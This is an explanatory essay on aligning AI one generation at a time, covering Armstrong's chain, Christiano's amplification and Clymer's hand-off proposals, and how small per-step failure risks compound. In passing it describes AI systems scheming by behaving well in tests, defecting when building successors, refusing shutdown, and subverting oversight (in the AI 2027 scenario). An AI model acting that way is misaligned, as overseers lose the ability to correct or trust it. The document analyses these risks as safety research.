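# How small failure risks compound when each generation of AI builds the next

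## What is the plan to align AI one generation at a time?

An AI system is aligned when it has the aims its developers intended and acts on them even when nobody is checking. Developers can roughly test this for current systems. Many researchers expect that AI will eventually become far-superhuman, or much better than the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work, and nobody knows how to check the aims of a system like that. One proposal is for humans to align only an AI about as capable as themselves. That AI then builds, tests and approves a slightly more capable successor, which does the same for the next, until the line reaches a far-superhuman AI. However, a small chance of failure at each handover, repeated often enough, may make failure almost certain. Some people who know this difficulty well still favour the plan, and their reasons start from the limits of human supervision.

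The standard way to align current systems is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a system's answers, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned good ratings. This works only to the extent that the raters can judge the answers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on alignment research at OpenAI, gives an example in *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). A superhuman system writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has invented. A human rater can't tell whether the code contains a security backdoor, so the training process has no basis for rewarding or penalising the system.

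How well humans can supervise an AI depends largely on how far its abilities exceed theirs. Aschenbrenner compares humans supervising a far-superhuman AI to a first grader supervising someone with a doctorate. If the AI is only somewhat above human level, he thinks the supervisor is more like a bright high-school student. He also helped run experiments at OpenAI in which a small language model supervised the training of a larger one, and he reports that the larger model's tendency to generalise closed some, but not all, of the gap between them. In what he calls the default plan, researchers therefore align somewhat-superhuman systems with methods close to today's, become confident that they can trust them, and use them to align the next systems.

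An AI supervisor might also have advantages over a human one. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, lists several in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025), a reply to the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict human extinction from superhuman AI. Developers could run many AI researchers at high speed. Clymer estimates that ten thousand copies of an excellent researcher, working at ten times human pace, would do more alignment research in months than the whole field has done so far. AI researchers might also find it easier than humans do to interpret another AI's internal workings, if both "think" in similar terms. Clymer puts the most weight on a third advantage, that the labour available for supervision would grow along with the capability that needs supervising.

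### The inductive argument

The reasoning has the form of a proof by mathematical induction, which shows that a claim is true of the first item in a series and that whenever it is true of one item, it is true of the next. Here the items are AIs. A₀ is the first AI that humans trust to build its successor, and A₁, A₂, … Aₙ are the AIs that follow.

- Base case: A₀ is aligned.
- Inductive step: for every k from 0 to n − 1, if Aₖ is aligned, then Aₖ builds and approves an Aₖ₊₁ that is aligned too.
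- Conclusion: Aₙ, the far-superhuman AI at the end, is aligned.

A step, or generation, is one act of building and approving a successor, and the chain is the whole sequence from A₀ to Aₙ. Humans are responsible only for the base case, which is aligning an AI near their own level. After that, each AI has to align a successor only slightly more capable than itself.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but there are two reasons to question the premises. First, in mathematics the inductive step holds without exception, whereas a real AI would align its successor with some probability below one, and those probabilities multiply along the chain. Second, "aligned" has to mean the same thing in the base case as in the inductive step, and much of the history of the idea is a search for a meaning that works in both.

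### Armstrong's chain

The mathematician Stuart Armstrong made an early version of the proposal in a paper that *AGI Chaining*, an AI Alignment Forum encyclopedia entry, dates to 2007. In March 2008, he described the paper as recently finished in *Chaining God*, a message to the SL4 mailing list (Armstrong, 2008). He began from the worry that the idea of limited humans guiding a supremely intelligent machine, which he called a GodAI, sounds ridiculous. He proposed putting a series of gradually less intelligent AIs between the GodAI and us, with a check on trustworthiness at every link. Humans would understand the first AI well enough to trust it, that AI would verify the next, and so on up to the GodAI.

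Armstrong also proposed using the chain to help humans evaluate possible values for the AI. He observed that people are hopeless at predicting the consequences of a moral system but fairly good at judging whether a given consequence is acceptable. So the GodAI would work out what a proposed set of values would lead to, and humans, through the intermediaries, would accept or reject the result. In a seminar abstract, Armstrong described this as replacing the hard problem of making an AI friendly with the somewhat easier problem of knowing whether to trust it.

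He acknowledged that the chain could fail in several ways. If an AI at any level declares itself untrustworthy, or another AI accuses it, the chain should collect diagnostic information and the humans should start again from scratch. They should also start again if the chain passes its integrity checks but behaves badly. If the AIs refuse to shut down and can enforce the refusal, humans can only negotiate and hope. Restarting only helps when someone notices the failure, and if the chain breaks invisibly, "we're probably doomed", in the words of the AI Alignment Forum entry.

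The method is also slow. Each AI may improve on its predecessor only as much as the predecessor can follow, and every restart goes back to a first AI that humans can understand. Armstrong accepted that this would mean giving up large benefits. He also doubted that the method would lead to anything near the best possible future, because the chain would learn only from people's current values.

### Christiano's iterated amplification

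Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, turned a similar idea into a training procedure called iterated amplification and distillation. It starts with a human, H, and an AI assistant, A[0], that learns to answer as H would. H then works with many copies of A[0] to handle questions that H could not handle alone (amplification). The developers train a new AI, A[1], to quickly give the answers that this slow team would give (distillation). A[1] then replaces A[0], and the cycle repeats. Each new AI learns from an overseer that the previous AI has made more capable. Researchers call the general pattern nested oversight, in which a trusted weaker AI oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one.

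Christiano explained part of the motive for this plan in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. Suppose an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument that no human can follow. The humans can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse everything they don't understand and permanently give up many things the AI could do for them. An overseer that understands a little less than the AI it judges, but a lot more than the humans, would offer a third option.

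Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out his doubts in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. Christiano replied that the difficulties were all legitimate, but that other approaches to alignment faced them too. One difficulty, called "X-and-only-X", is that it is hard to train an AI to do X without it also learning something unintended. This is a problem in a chain of AIs because anything extra that one AI learns becomes part of the overseer for the next.

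### Why good behaviour does not pass along the chain

In 2018, after a discussion with Christiano, Armstrong returned to the induction and argued that it fails on the most natural reading of "aligned". On that reading, an aligned AI is "nice", meaning that it behaves sensibly when left to act on its own. But an AI may be nice only because it lacks the power to do certain things or has never thought of certain policies. So A[n] can be nice and faithfully pass on its aims, and A[n+1] can still be dangerous because it is more powerful.

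A commenter offered him the example of an AI whose aims are faulty only in how much energy it is willing to use. The first version draws one watt, and each improved version draws ten times as much as the last. For several generations nobody has reason to care. After ten improvements it draws ten gigawatts, the output of several large power stations, and nine generations later it draws ten billion gigawatts, which is a catastrophe. The flaw was present from the start, but no test of the early versions would have shown any harm from it.

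Christiano agreed that he did not mean niceness in this sense. To him, an aligned AI takes no unaligned actions itself and assesses the decisions of the more capable AI above it in a way that preserves alignment. "Alignment" again includes both parts, so an aligned AI approves only successors that will also preserve alignment.

That property does pass from step to step, almost by definition, but it is hard to establish for A[0]. People can check whether A[0] is nice by watching what it does. To check whether it has Christiano's property, they must establish that it will correctly judge a more capable AI, that the AI it approves will correctly judge the next, and so on through systems that do not exist yet and will have options nobody has considered. Armstrong found this far less intuitive than the original picture, and he seems right. The chain was appealing because humans only had to check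 something near their own level, but now they have to verify a fact about the entire chain by examining its first member.

He went on to ask what would happen with any concept of alignment, C, that one might put into the argument, and expected one of four outcomes:

1. C does not pass from one AI to the next.
2. C already contains the whole of what a friendly AI should value. The induction works, but it adds nothing, since the problem was solved before the chain began.
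3. C passes along the chain and does some real work, but it is too narrow to amount to a good specification of what the AI should value.
4. C passes along, and the AI at the end is friendly, but only one or two steps were ever needed.

He thought the first three were more likely than the fourth, and he offered the list as intuition that further research might correct. When a reader asked what the fourth could look like, he suggested a set of values that would be friendly once a few specific problems had been solved. To solve them, people would build a few levels of higher intelligence under tight constraints and then stop. If he is right about this, a successful chain would be short, and small risks would have few generations over which to compound.

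The best reply Armstrong received concerned the kind of AI that starts the chain. His four outcomes are persuasive if every AI in the chain pursues a fixed, simple goal, because that goal is then either right from the outset or wrong throughout. One of Christiano's early AIs could instead aim to help people while being uncertain how best to do it, and so ask them for feedback and defer to them where appropriate. Such an AI might go through many rounds of amplification before it settled what people value, and the steps in between would matter. Armstrong's list does not rule this out. But nobody has shown that this willingness to defer survives a large increase in capability, so the inductive step remains unproven.

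### Handing alignment work to AI

Clymer's 2025 posts restate the plan for AI agents that do research, which companies now expect to build. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, he proposes that human safety researchers should aim to replace themselves with trustworthy AI agents and leave the alignment of far-superhuman AI to those agents. One of his strategies is the iterated hand-off, in which an AI system M₁ has the single task of building a more capable M₂ that can itself take over. M₁ must be more capable than the people it replaces at everything the task involves, which he expects to be fairly easy to test, and more trustworthy than they are, which he expects to be harder. Humans also make mistakes, leak secrets and collude, so the hand-off is justified if it is safer than keeping them in charge, even when neither option is safe.

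In the later post's plan, developers first train agents to do machine-learning research tasks that would take a human expert twelve months, and check that the agents follow instructions on them. They then ask these agents to create a system that can be trusted with 24-month tasks, and the new system extends the range again. Clymer sees two ways for a 12-month agent to train something better than itself. Many such agents can jointly score one longer piece of work. Or they can collect hard forecasting questions whose answers are already known and withhold the answers from the trainee, which lets them grade work they could not have done themselves.

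Yudkowsky compared the idea to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on. Clymer answered that "controlling" should be "creating". An agent can control its successor during short tasks, meaning the successor has no opportunity to do harm, but it has to trust the successor to build the next one. Control therefore doesn't carry through the chain, but he claims that trust does. Christiano had drawn a similar distinction for Armstrong. Another commenter argued that many short stretches of work can't replace one long one, because some problems have to be worked through in sequence by a single mind, and that a collection of safe parts is not generally safe as a whole. Clymer conceded that the ladder was only an illustration and probably a poor design. He expects early AI successors to train the next ones much as humans trained them,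 and to find better methods later.

Clymer has the most trouble with the objection about the base case. A commenter on *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* wrote that the chain has to start from an aligned system, that we do not have one, and that people should not mistake systems that are not yet dangerous for aligned ones. Armstrong had made much the same objection about niceness. Clymer responds that the first AI only has to follow instructions on research tasks similar to those it trained on, and does not have to be fit to rule the world. He is unsure whether early human-level agents will do this or will scheme, meaning behave well in tests while pursuing other aims.

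The most detailed version of the plan still has this difficulty. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* proposes handing over to AIs only slightly above the minimum capability for the job, partly because weaker AIs are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. Those AIs would do virtually all the work of building aligned successors. The paper mostly sets scheming aside as a separate problem, but it still describes making later hand-offs go well as an open-ended, conceptually loaded task whose output humans cannot effectively check. The first AIs' skill at this task is therefore their most important quality and the hardest for their makers to measure.

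The hand-over need not happen all at once. Redwood Research also describes partial deference, in which developers trust AIs with some tasks while humans keep doing others. For example, if the AIs were safe to rely on for everything except strategic choices, humans could keep making those choices until they could trust a later generation of AIs to make them. The post advises moving to full deference once the AIs are good enough to make their successors better aligned and wiser, because human labour could quickly become uncompetitive.

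### What counts as a failed step

A step fails when the successor no longer has the intended aims or no longer checks its own successor faithfully. An AI with good aims but poor judgement about the next AI breaks the chain as surely as a hostile one, but a generation later. This definition follows the two halves of Christiano's property. It does not include good behaviour as a criterion, for the reason Armstrong gives.

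Some failures are sudden. In Clymer's example, an agent reasons that it will do its six-month tasks safely and then defect once it is responsible for creating the next successor. Its builder had the intended aims but the agent does not, so the failure occurs at a single step, even if no one notices it at the time. Clymer hopes that such reasoning will leave traces that a careful builder can detect.

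Alignment can also fail gradually, through drift, in which small changes in an AI's aims accumulate over generations without any single step looking like a failure. Suppose each generation reads its instructions a little more loosely than its builder did, and each builder tests its successor against its own reading. Every successor passes, but after thirty generations the latest reading may have little in common with the one the developers intended, unless a later AI notices the change and reverses it. The definition of failure compares a successor's aims with the intended aims, not with its builder's, so the step at which the accumulated departure becomes too large counts as the failure, even though it changed no more than the steps before it. A step's chance of failing therefore depends on how far the aims have already moved.

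## How does a small risk per generation add up?

The arithmetic is simplest when every step has the same chance of failing, though that chance can depend on how earlier steps went. Suppose there are 1,000 chains, and each step breaks 10% of those still intact. The first step breaks 100 and leaves 900. The second breaks 90 and leaves 810, and the third leaves 729. After five steps about 590 are intact, so a five-step chain has about a 41% chance of failing somewhere.

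If ε is the per-step failure probability, a chain survives one step with probability 1 − ε and n steps with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The cumulative failure probability, or the chance that at least one step fails, is what remains:

cumulative failure probability = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

| Per-step failure probability (ε) | 5 steps | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 65% | over 99.99% | practically 100% |
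| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

A common shortcut is to multiply the risk per step, ε, by the number of steps, n. For a 1% risk over ten steps, this gives 10%, close to the true 9.6%. The shortcut overestimates the risk because it applies ε to all the original chains at every step, including those that have already broken. The error is small while nε is below about 10%, but it grows with nε, and for a 1% risk over 200 steps the shortcut gives an impossible 200%. A better approximation for small ε is 1 − e^(−nε), where e is about 2.718. It depends only on nε, so 1% over 100 steps and 0.1% over 1,000 steps both give about 63%.

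If each step has a probability ε of failing, a failure somewhere in the chain becomes more likely than not after about 0.69/ε steps (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). This happens at the seventh step if ε is 10%, the 69th if it is 1%, and the 693rd if it is 0.1%. Making each step ten times safer therefore allows a chain about ten times as long for the same total risk.

In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, calculates that the accuracy of a 99.9% accurate alignment technique would fall to 95.12% after 50 generations and 60.5% after 500 (the second figure should be 60.6%). This calculation applies to a chain of AI generations only if "99.9% accurate" means that each generation has a 99.9% chance of being aligned. A model that gives acceptable answers to 99.9% of test questions could have a much higher or much lower chance than 99.9% of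 producing an aligned successor.

The formula also leaves out the base case, which is the chance that humans align A₀. If that chance is 90% and the chance that every later step succeeds is 95%, the whole plan has about an 86% chance of success.

### Working back from an acceptable total

Developers could instead start from the total risk they will accept, T, and work out what each step may contribute:

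ε = 1 − (1 − T)^(1/n)

To keep the total risk of failure at 5% over 20 steps, the risk per step can be at most about 0.26%, or one in 390. The limit falls to about 0.05% per step over 100 steps, and to about 0.005%, or one in 19,500, over 1,000 steps. Even a total risk of 50% over 20 steps allows a risk of only about 3.4% per step.

Dividing 5% by 20 gives nearly the same answer, 0.25%, and keeps the total risk to at most 5% however the failures are related. This is because the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Statisticians use this fact in the Bonferroni correction, which limits false positives when they run many tests on the same data.

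The risk budget has to cover rejected candidates too, because every test of a bad candidate is a chance to approve it by mistake. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for approving changes to a learning system. The rule counts every test against the budget, including the tests that candidates fail. If an AI tests ten candidates for each successor it approves, a chain of 20 generations involves 200 tests, and splitting a 5% budget evenly leaves 0.025% for each test.

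One of their experiments shows how fast errors accumulate without a budget. They simulated 2,000 runs of a program that computes integrals numerically and repeatedly proposes changes to its own settings. Each run lasted 40 rounds, and one version of the program adopted any change that did better on a quick screen of eight tasks. At one of the two accuracy levels they tried, 76.5% of this version's runs adopted at least one change that was not an improvement. A constant error rate of about 3.6% per round would produce the same percentage. Many of these errors may have been harmless, since the count includes changes that made no difference.

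### Steps with different risks

So far ε has been the same at every step. In general each step has its own value, ε₁ for the first, ε₂ for the second and so on, where each is the chance that the step fails given that all earlier steps succeeded. The chain rule of probability then gives the chance that the whole chain succeeds:

P(all n steps succeed) = (1 − ε₁) × (1 − ε₂) × … × (1 − εₙ)

This is always exact, whether or not the failures are independent, because each factor already takes account of what happened before it.

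Independence matters when someone estimates the risk of one step and uses that number for all of them. Suppose developers judge, before the chain starts, that each of two steps has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the second step still has a 90% chance of succeeding after the first succeeds, and the total risk is 19%. If both failures could come only from one shared flaw, success at the first step shows that the flaw is absent, so the second step is certain to succeed and the total risk is 10%. The chain rule gives the right answer in both cases, but (1 − ε)ⁿ with ε at 10% is right only in the first.

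The risk per step can also rise along the chain, for example because of drift. Suppose the first step has a 0.1% risk of failure and each step is 5% riskier than the last, so the second has a risk of 0.105%. Over a hundred steps, the chance of at least one failure is about 93%, compared with 9.5% if the risk stayed at 0.1%, although no single step has a risk above 13%. A low failure rate in the first few generations is therefore weak evidence about the whole chain unless there is reason to think the rate will not climb.

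### Yudkowsky's billion modifications

Yudkowsky drew a much stronger conclusion from the same arithmetic. He was arguing online with people who thought a collection of imperfect precautions could make AI reasonably safe. He considered an AI that rewrites its own code perhaps a billion times. If each rewrite carries an independent chance of corrupting the AI's goals, he argued, the chance that at least one of them does so is nearly 1. A designer might believe the precautions have a 40% chance of working when the real chance is close to zero. He concluded that designers have to remove the recurring chance of failure, since reducing it is not enough.

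Taken literally, Yudkowsky's "any" chance is too strong. A risk of one in a trillion per rewrite would add up to only 0.1% over a billion rewrites. But a risk of one in a billion adds up to 63%, and one in a million makes failure a practical certainty. To hold the total to 5%, the risk per rewrite could be at most about five in 100 billion. Yudkowsky's conclusion is right for any failure rate that ordinary engineering and testing could plausibly deliver. It depends heavily on there being a billion rewrites, though, and a chain of AI generations might be far shorter.

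He proposed that the AI should prove mathematically that each rewrite preserves its goals, which looked feasible because computer chips behave so predictably. He did not claim that this would be perfectly safe. The proofs could rest on a false assumption, but the AI takes that risk only once, so it does not grow with each new proof. If the assumptions have a 10% chance of being wrong, and nothing else can go wrong, the total risk is 10% whether the AI rewrites itself 20 times or a billion times.

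Another participant thought statistics could do the same job. Yudkowsky had asked how any test could establish a failure chance as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰ without trying 10¹⁰⁰ examples. The participant replied that some claims need far fewer. For instance, about 1.2 million independent samples are enough to measure the average of scores between 0 and 1 to within 0.01, with a chance of error below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Yudkowsky said he would accept such a guarantee from any source if its assumptions were true, but he expected the assumptions to be the problem. The samples must come from exactly the conditions the AI will later face, and a more capable successor will face new ones.

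Automatic checks also have a limit. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) models AIs as programs, with a gate that must always decide whether to accept a proposed update. If the proposals can refer to the gate, no gate can guarantee that it will accept every improvement and reject everything else. This holds even if the gate uses randomness or is hidden from the program that makes the proposals.

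This theorem does not rule out Yudkowsky's approach, because a gate can give up the second guarantee. A gate that rejects every update never accepts a bad one. A gate that accepts only updates it can prove are good also never accepts a bad one, if its assumptions hold, but it will reject some good successors.

Both guarantees become possible again if the evaluation has a fixed limit and the number of proposals is finite. But they then apply only to the limited score that the gate measures. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that updates can raise this score in every round while the true score falls, so a chain could pass every check without error and still end up misaligned.

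### Risks that shrink

One reply to Yudkowsky was that the risk at each step does not have to be zero if it shrinks fast enough. Suppose the chances of failure at successive steps are 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on. They add up to 0.0111…, so the total risk never exceeds about 1.1%, however many steps follow.

Whether a chain of AI generations can last depends on S, the sum of the failure risks at all the steps. The cumulative failure probability is never more than S, because adding the risks counts each one in full even though some chains have already failed. It is never less than 1 − e^(−S), because the chance of surviving a step with risk ε is 1 − ε, which is never more than e^(−ε). If S grows without limit, e^(−S) approaches zero and an endless chain is certain to fail. If S is finite and no single step is certain to fail, the chain has some chance of lasting for ever, but that chance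 can be tiny. When S is 5, for example, the total failure probability is above 99%, so a safe chain needs S to be small as well as finite.

Even if the risk at each step shrinks towards zero, the chance that every step succeeds can also fall towards zero. Suppose the risks are 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 and so on. The chance of success is then 9/10 × 10/11 × 11/12 × …, in which each numerator cancels the denominator before it, leaving 9/(n + 9) after n steps. That is one half after nine steps and 9% after 90. The same happens whenever the risk at step k is proportional to 1/k, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit.

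The table below compares four chains that all start with a 1% risk at the first step.

| Risk at step k | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.99% | practically 100% |
| 1% divided by k | 2.9% | 5.1% | 7.2% | 19% |
| 1% divided by k² | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| A tenth of the previous risk | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

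The second row fails the condition, but it would take roughly 10³⁰ steps for failure to become more likely than not. For a finite chain, the size of the sum up to the last step matters more than whether the infinite sum converges.

Yudkowsky asked how the risks could fall with each generation if they were independent. They could, because independent events can have different probabilities, and he granted that the risks might fall in principle. Humanity or weaker AIs might, given a long time, solve many problems for the AI that is modifying itself. He thought this implausible, and he thought it absurd to suppose that anyone could know the falling rates well enough to rely on them. Whether the risks fall depends on whether later AIs become better at finding errors, which arithmetic can't settle.

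Another suggestion was to limit the total risk directly, without estimating the risk of each step. Every AI would get a quality score between 0 and 1, where 0 means an irreversible failure. An AI could build a successor only if the successor's expected score was at least as high as its own. If the first AI scores 0.95, the average score over many chains of successors never falls below 0.95. Failed chains score 0 and intact ones score at most 1, so at least 95% of the chains must stay intact, however long they run.

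A third participant objected that this only restates the problem, because nobody knows how to construct such a score or guarantee that an AI will follow the rule. The proposer partly agreed, but thought the restatement useful because it suggests accepting a risk only when doing so is expected to provide information that reduces later risks.

### What a smaller risk costs

An AI can lower its risk of approving a bad successor by being more selective, but it will then reject more good ones. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026), a single-author preprint, analyzes this tradeoff for a gate that scores each proposed change and accepts those that look safe, assuming that safe and unsafe changes can get similar scores. If the chance of accepting an unsafe change falls as 1/n² with the number of proposals, n, the total chance of failure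 stays limited. But the chance of accepting a safe change then falls so quickly that the system will almost surely stop improving after finitely many changes.

Even over a limited run, keeping the total risk low means rejecting most improvements. Scrivens considers a million proposals where the average scores of safe and unsafe changes are one standard deviation apart, and where the chances of accepting an unsafe change add up to 1. The best possible gate of this kind would accept about 87 improvements. By the same formula, a gate allowed a 0.25% chance of accepting each unsafe proposal, as in the 20-step budget, would accept only about 3.5% of the good ones. In three systems that Scrivens measured, the averages were less than a tenth of a standard deviation apart, so a gate with the same allowance could hardly tell good proposals from bad.

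Scrivens proposes a gate that accepts a change only if it can be proven safe, for example by showing that it stays within a small region around settings already known to be safe. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the gate accepted about 35% of the safe changes and none of the unsafe ones. That result assumes a correct estimate of how sharply the model responds to changes. But a new generation of AI, trained from scratch, would probably fall far outside any such safe region.

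A builder could also collect more evidence about each candidate. In the scheme that Wu and colleagues propose, a stricter error allowance requires relatively few extra test cases, because the number needed grows only logarithmically as the allowance shrinks. Suppose a candidate improves an average score by five percentage points, and the builder wants a 90% chance of recognising it. Their formula gives about 12,600 comparisons for an error allowance of 0.25%, and about 20,900 for an allowance a thousand times stricter.

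They also give a way to divide an error budget over a chain of unknown length. For a 5% total, test number k may have an error chance of 5% divided by k(k + 1), which gives 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. However long the chain, these allowances never add up to more than 5%, so the chance of any error stays within 5% even if the errors are related. But the twentieth test has to be about 21 times stricter than under an even split over 20 tests.

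Two assumptions make this hard to apply to a chain of AIs. The tests compare average scores on a fixed measure, and nobody has a measure of whether an AI will faithfully check its successor. Wu and colleagues also require that the system never alter the part that runs the tests and tracks the budget. In the chain, each successor takes over the checking, so every generation replaces the part that must stay the same for their guarantee to hold.

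## How many steps lie between human-level and far-superhuman AI?

Estimates of the number of steps, n, run from one or two to a billion, mostly because people count different things as a step.

A smaller n does not by itself make the plan safer. Suppose training a new model involves a million small changes, each with a one in 100 million chance of corrupting the model's aims. Counting changes gives an n of a million and an ε of 0.000001%, while counting models gives an n of one and an ε of about 1%. The total risk is about 1% either way, so a value of n is useful only alongside a failure rate for the same unit.

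### Individual self-modifications

The largest count is Yudkowsky's billion steps, which assumes an AI that keeps rewriting its own code. Each version chooses the next change, so one corrupted version could corrupt everything after it. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies AIs that approve the construction of very similar AIs with the same goals. Yudkowsky singled out the changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as those to code that affects how the AI represents or interprets its goals.

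If only changes to goal-related code matter, n, the number of steps that carry risk, could be much smaller than a billion. For example, if one rewrite in a million touches goal-related code, a billion rewrites include 1,000 risky ones, and keeping the total risk to 5% allows each of those a risk of about 0.005%.

This assumes a program whose parts have separate jobs. Current AI systems are neural networks, which developers train rather than write, and one training update can adjust the whole network. *The Problem*, an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that these systems have no dedicated "badness" circuits that developers could monitor. If nobody can tell which changes might affect a network's aims, every change has to count as a step.

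If a step is defined as one act of building and approving a model, a single step can include a billion training updates, because developers test the model after training it rather than approving each update.

The distinction would be less clear if an AI kept learning while it worked. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes this in a scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain. In March 2027, three data centres run copies of an AI named Agent-2 to produce training data, and two more update Agent-2, which gets smarter every day. If each day's version counts as the builder of the next, a year contains 365 steps, and a total failure risk of 5% allows about 0.014% per step.

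### Model releases

Companies build and test each new model as a unit, so releases fit the definition better, but the count depends on which releases qualify. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* reported the start of the next rollout on 3 September 2026. The gap between flagship models fell from 29 months to 13. Anthropic's Opus models have changed in smaller increments, with roughly one new version every two months. They went from version 4.6 in February 2026 through 4.7, 4.8 and 5 to 5.5. Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* reported the latest launch on 22 September.

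The number of releases also depends on how long it takes to get from human-level to far-superhuman AI. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland estimates that the step from an AI that can do all of a company's coding to superintelligence has a 30% chance of taking less than a year and a 60% chance of taking less than three years. At the 2026 pace, one to three years would bring one to three flagship models, or six to 18 smaller updates.

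Progress might speed up once AIs do the research. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to make a decade of machine-learning progress in perhaps less than a year. If each new model still brought as much progress as it does now, a decade's worth would take about nine flagship models or 60 smaller updates, however quickly they arrived.

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one index, and record scores on it offer another way to measure a decade's progress. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives that model a record score of 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 and 125.8 for GPT-4. Another Epoch AI analysis from the same month puts the recent trend at about 14 points a year. A decade at that rate would add about 140 points, or about eight times the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. However, no score on the index marks where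 AI becomes far-superhuman, so the index can't be used to tell whether a decade's progress would be enough.

Public releases could also miss the most important steps. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain keeps its best models in house and uses them for its own research. But some releases may just be the previous model with more training, and humans still approve all of them. Today's releases are therefore at most a guide to the pace of a future chain.

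### Doublings of task length

Clymer's ladder measures steps in doublings of task length, so the count doesn't depend on a company's release schedule. Each AI creates a successor that can do tasks twice as long, starting with 3 months of human work and eventually reaching many decades. The number of doublings between two lengths is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. Fifty years is 200 times as long as three months, so reaching it takes 7.6 doublings, or eight steps. A thousand years is 4,000 times as long as three months and takes 12 steps. Starting at 12 months, as in Clymer's later post, reduces each total by two.

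The number of steps depends little on the endpoint, because doubling the final length of work adds only one step. Even reaching a million years of work from a three-month start would take only 22 steps.

Current AIs are still below the starting point. METR, which tests AI capabilities, estimates the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, which is five doublings from 16. Humans would have to supervise those doublings before AIs began building their successors. Completing a task half the time is also a far weaker standard than being trustworthy enough to build a successor.

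As Kokotajlo and colleagues note, METR found that the length of coding tasks AI can handle doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If each step is one doubling, eight steps at the faster rate would take two years and eight months, and 12 would take four years.

But the AI Futures Project expects the doublings to get easier, because some future AI should outperform humans at tasks of any length, and steady doubling would never reach that point. If so, a single generation might pass several rungs. The size of this effect is very uncertain. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing the one parameter that sets how the difficulty of doublings changes could move the AI Futures Project's date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The note suggests that task length may be too poorly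 defined to settle the parameter's value.

A longer task also doesn't necessarily require greater intelligence. Aschenbrenner distinguishes an AI that is "quantitatively" superhuman, such as one that writes a million lines of code, from one that is "qualitatively" superhuman, such as one that invents quantum physics when its supervisor understands only Newton's. Doublings of task length measure quantitative ability more directly than qualitative ability. Clymer could reply that a thousand years of an excellent researcher's thought would probably include ideas as new as quantum physics. That seems plausible, but an AI that reaches such ideas quickly may be harder to check than one that works through every intermediate step, and a scale based on task length would rate the two AIs the same.

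### Scenarios and forecasts

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published on 3 April 2025, Agent-2 helps to build Agent-3, which by March 2027 is better at coding than the best human engineers. In April, OpenBrain's safety team gets inconclusive evidence about whether Agent-3 is aligned, but puts it to work on aligning the next generation anyway. Agent-4 later subverts human oversight while preparing to shape Agent-5. If the chain starts with Agent-3, the first AI in the story to work on aligning its successor, there are only two steps to Agent-5.

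The scenario assumes that automated research speeds up progress so much that the milestones from superhuman coding to superintelligence fall within months of each other. The team was very uncertain about the dates, and its new model in December 2025 put fully automated coding about three to five years later than its earlier one. A later start doesn't by itself change the number of generations.

The count of two leaves out a lot of rebuilding, because Agent-3 improves through repeated cycles of amplification and distillation, much as in Christiano's plan. If each cycle counts as a generation, Agent-3 alone is a chain of several generations. Even with only two steps, the story does not stay safe. Agent-3 tries to do what looks good to OpenBrain rather than what is good, and Agent-4 works against its overseers.

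The AI Futures Project's model from December 2025 has no named generations, but it defines five levels of capability:

- An automated coder can do all the coding work of a project to build advanced AI.
- A superhuman AI researcher can also choose research directions and interpret experiments as well as the best human researcher, so it can fully automate AI research.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is ahead of the project's best human researcher by twice the gap between that researcher and the median one.
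- A top-human-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- An artificial superintelligence is ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

There are four gaps between these levels, so n would be four if each generation moved up exactly one level. But one generation could move up two levels, or it could take several generations to move up one. In the group's simulations, the time from the second level to the last ranges from months to much longer, because in some runs progress stalls until the project gets more computing power. In the fastest runs, each doubling of capability usually takes less time than the one before. Whether this happens depends largely on whether AIs get better at choosing what to research faster than new ideas become harder to find.

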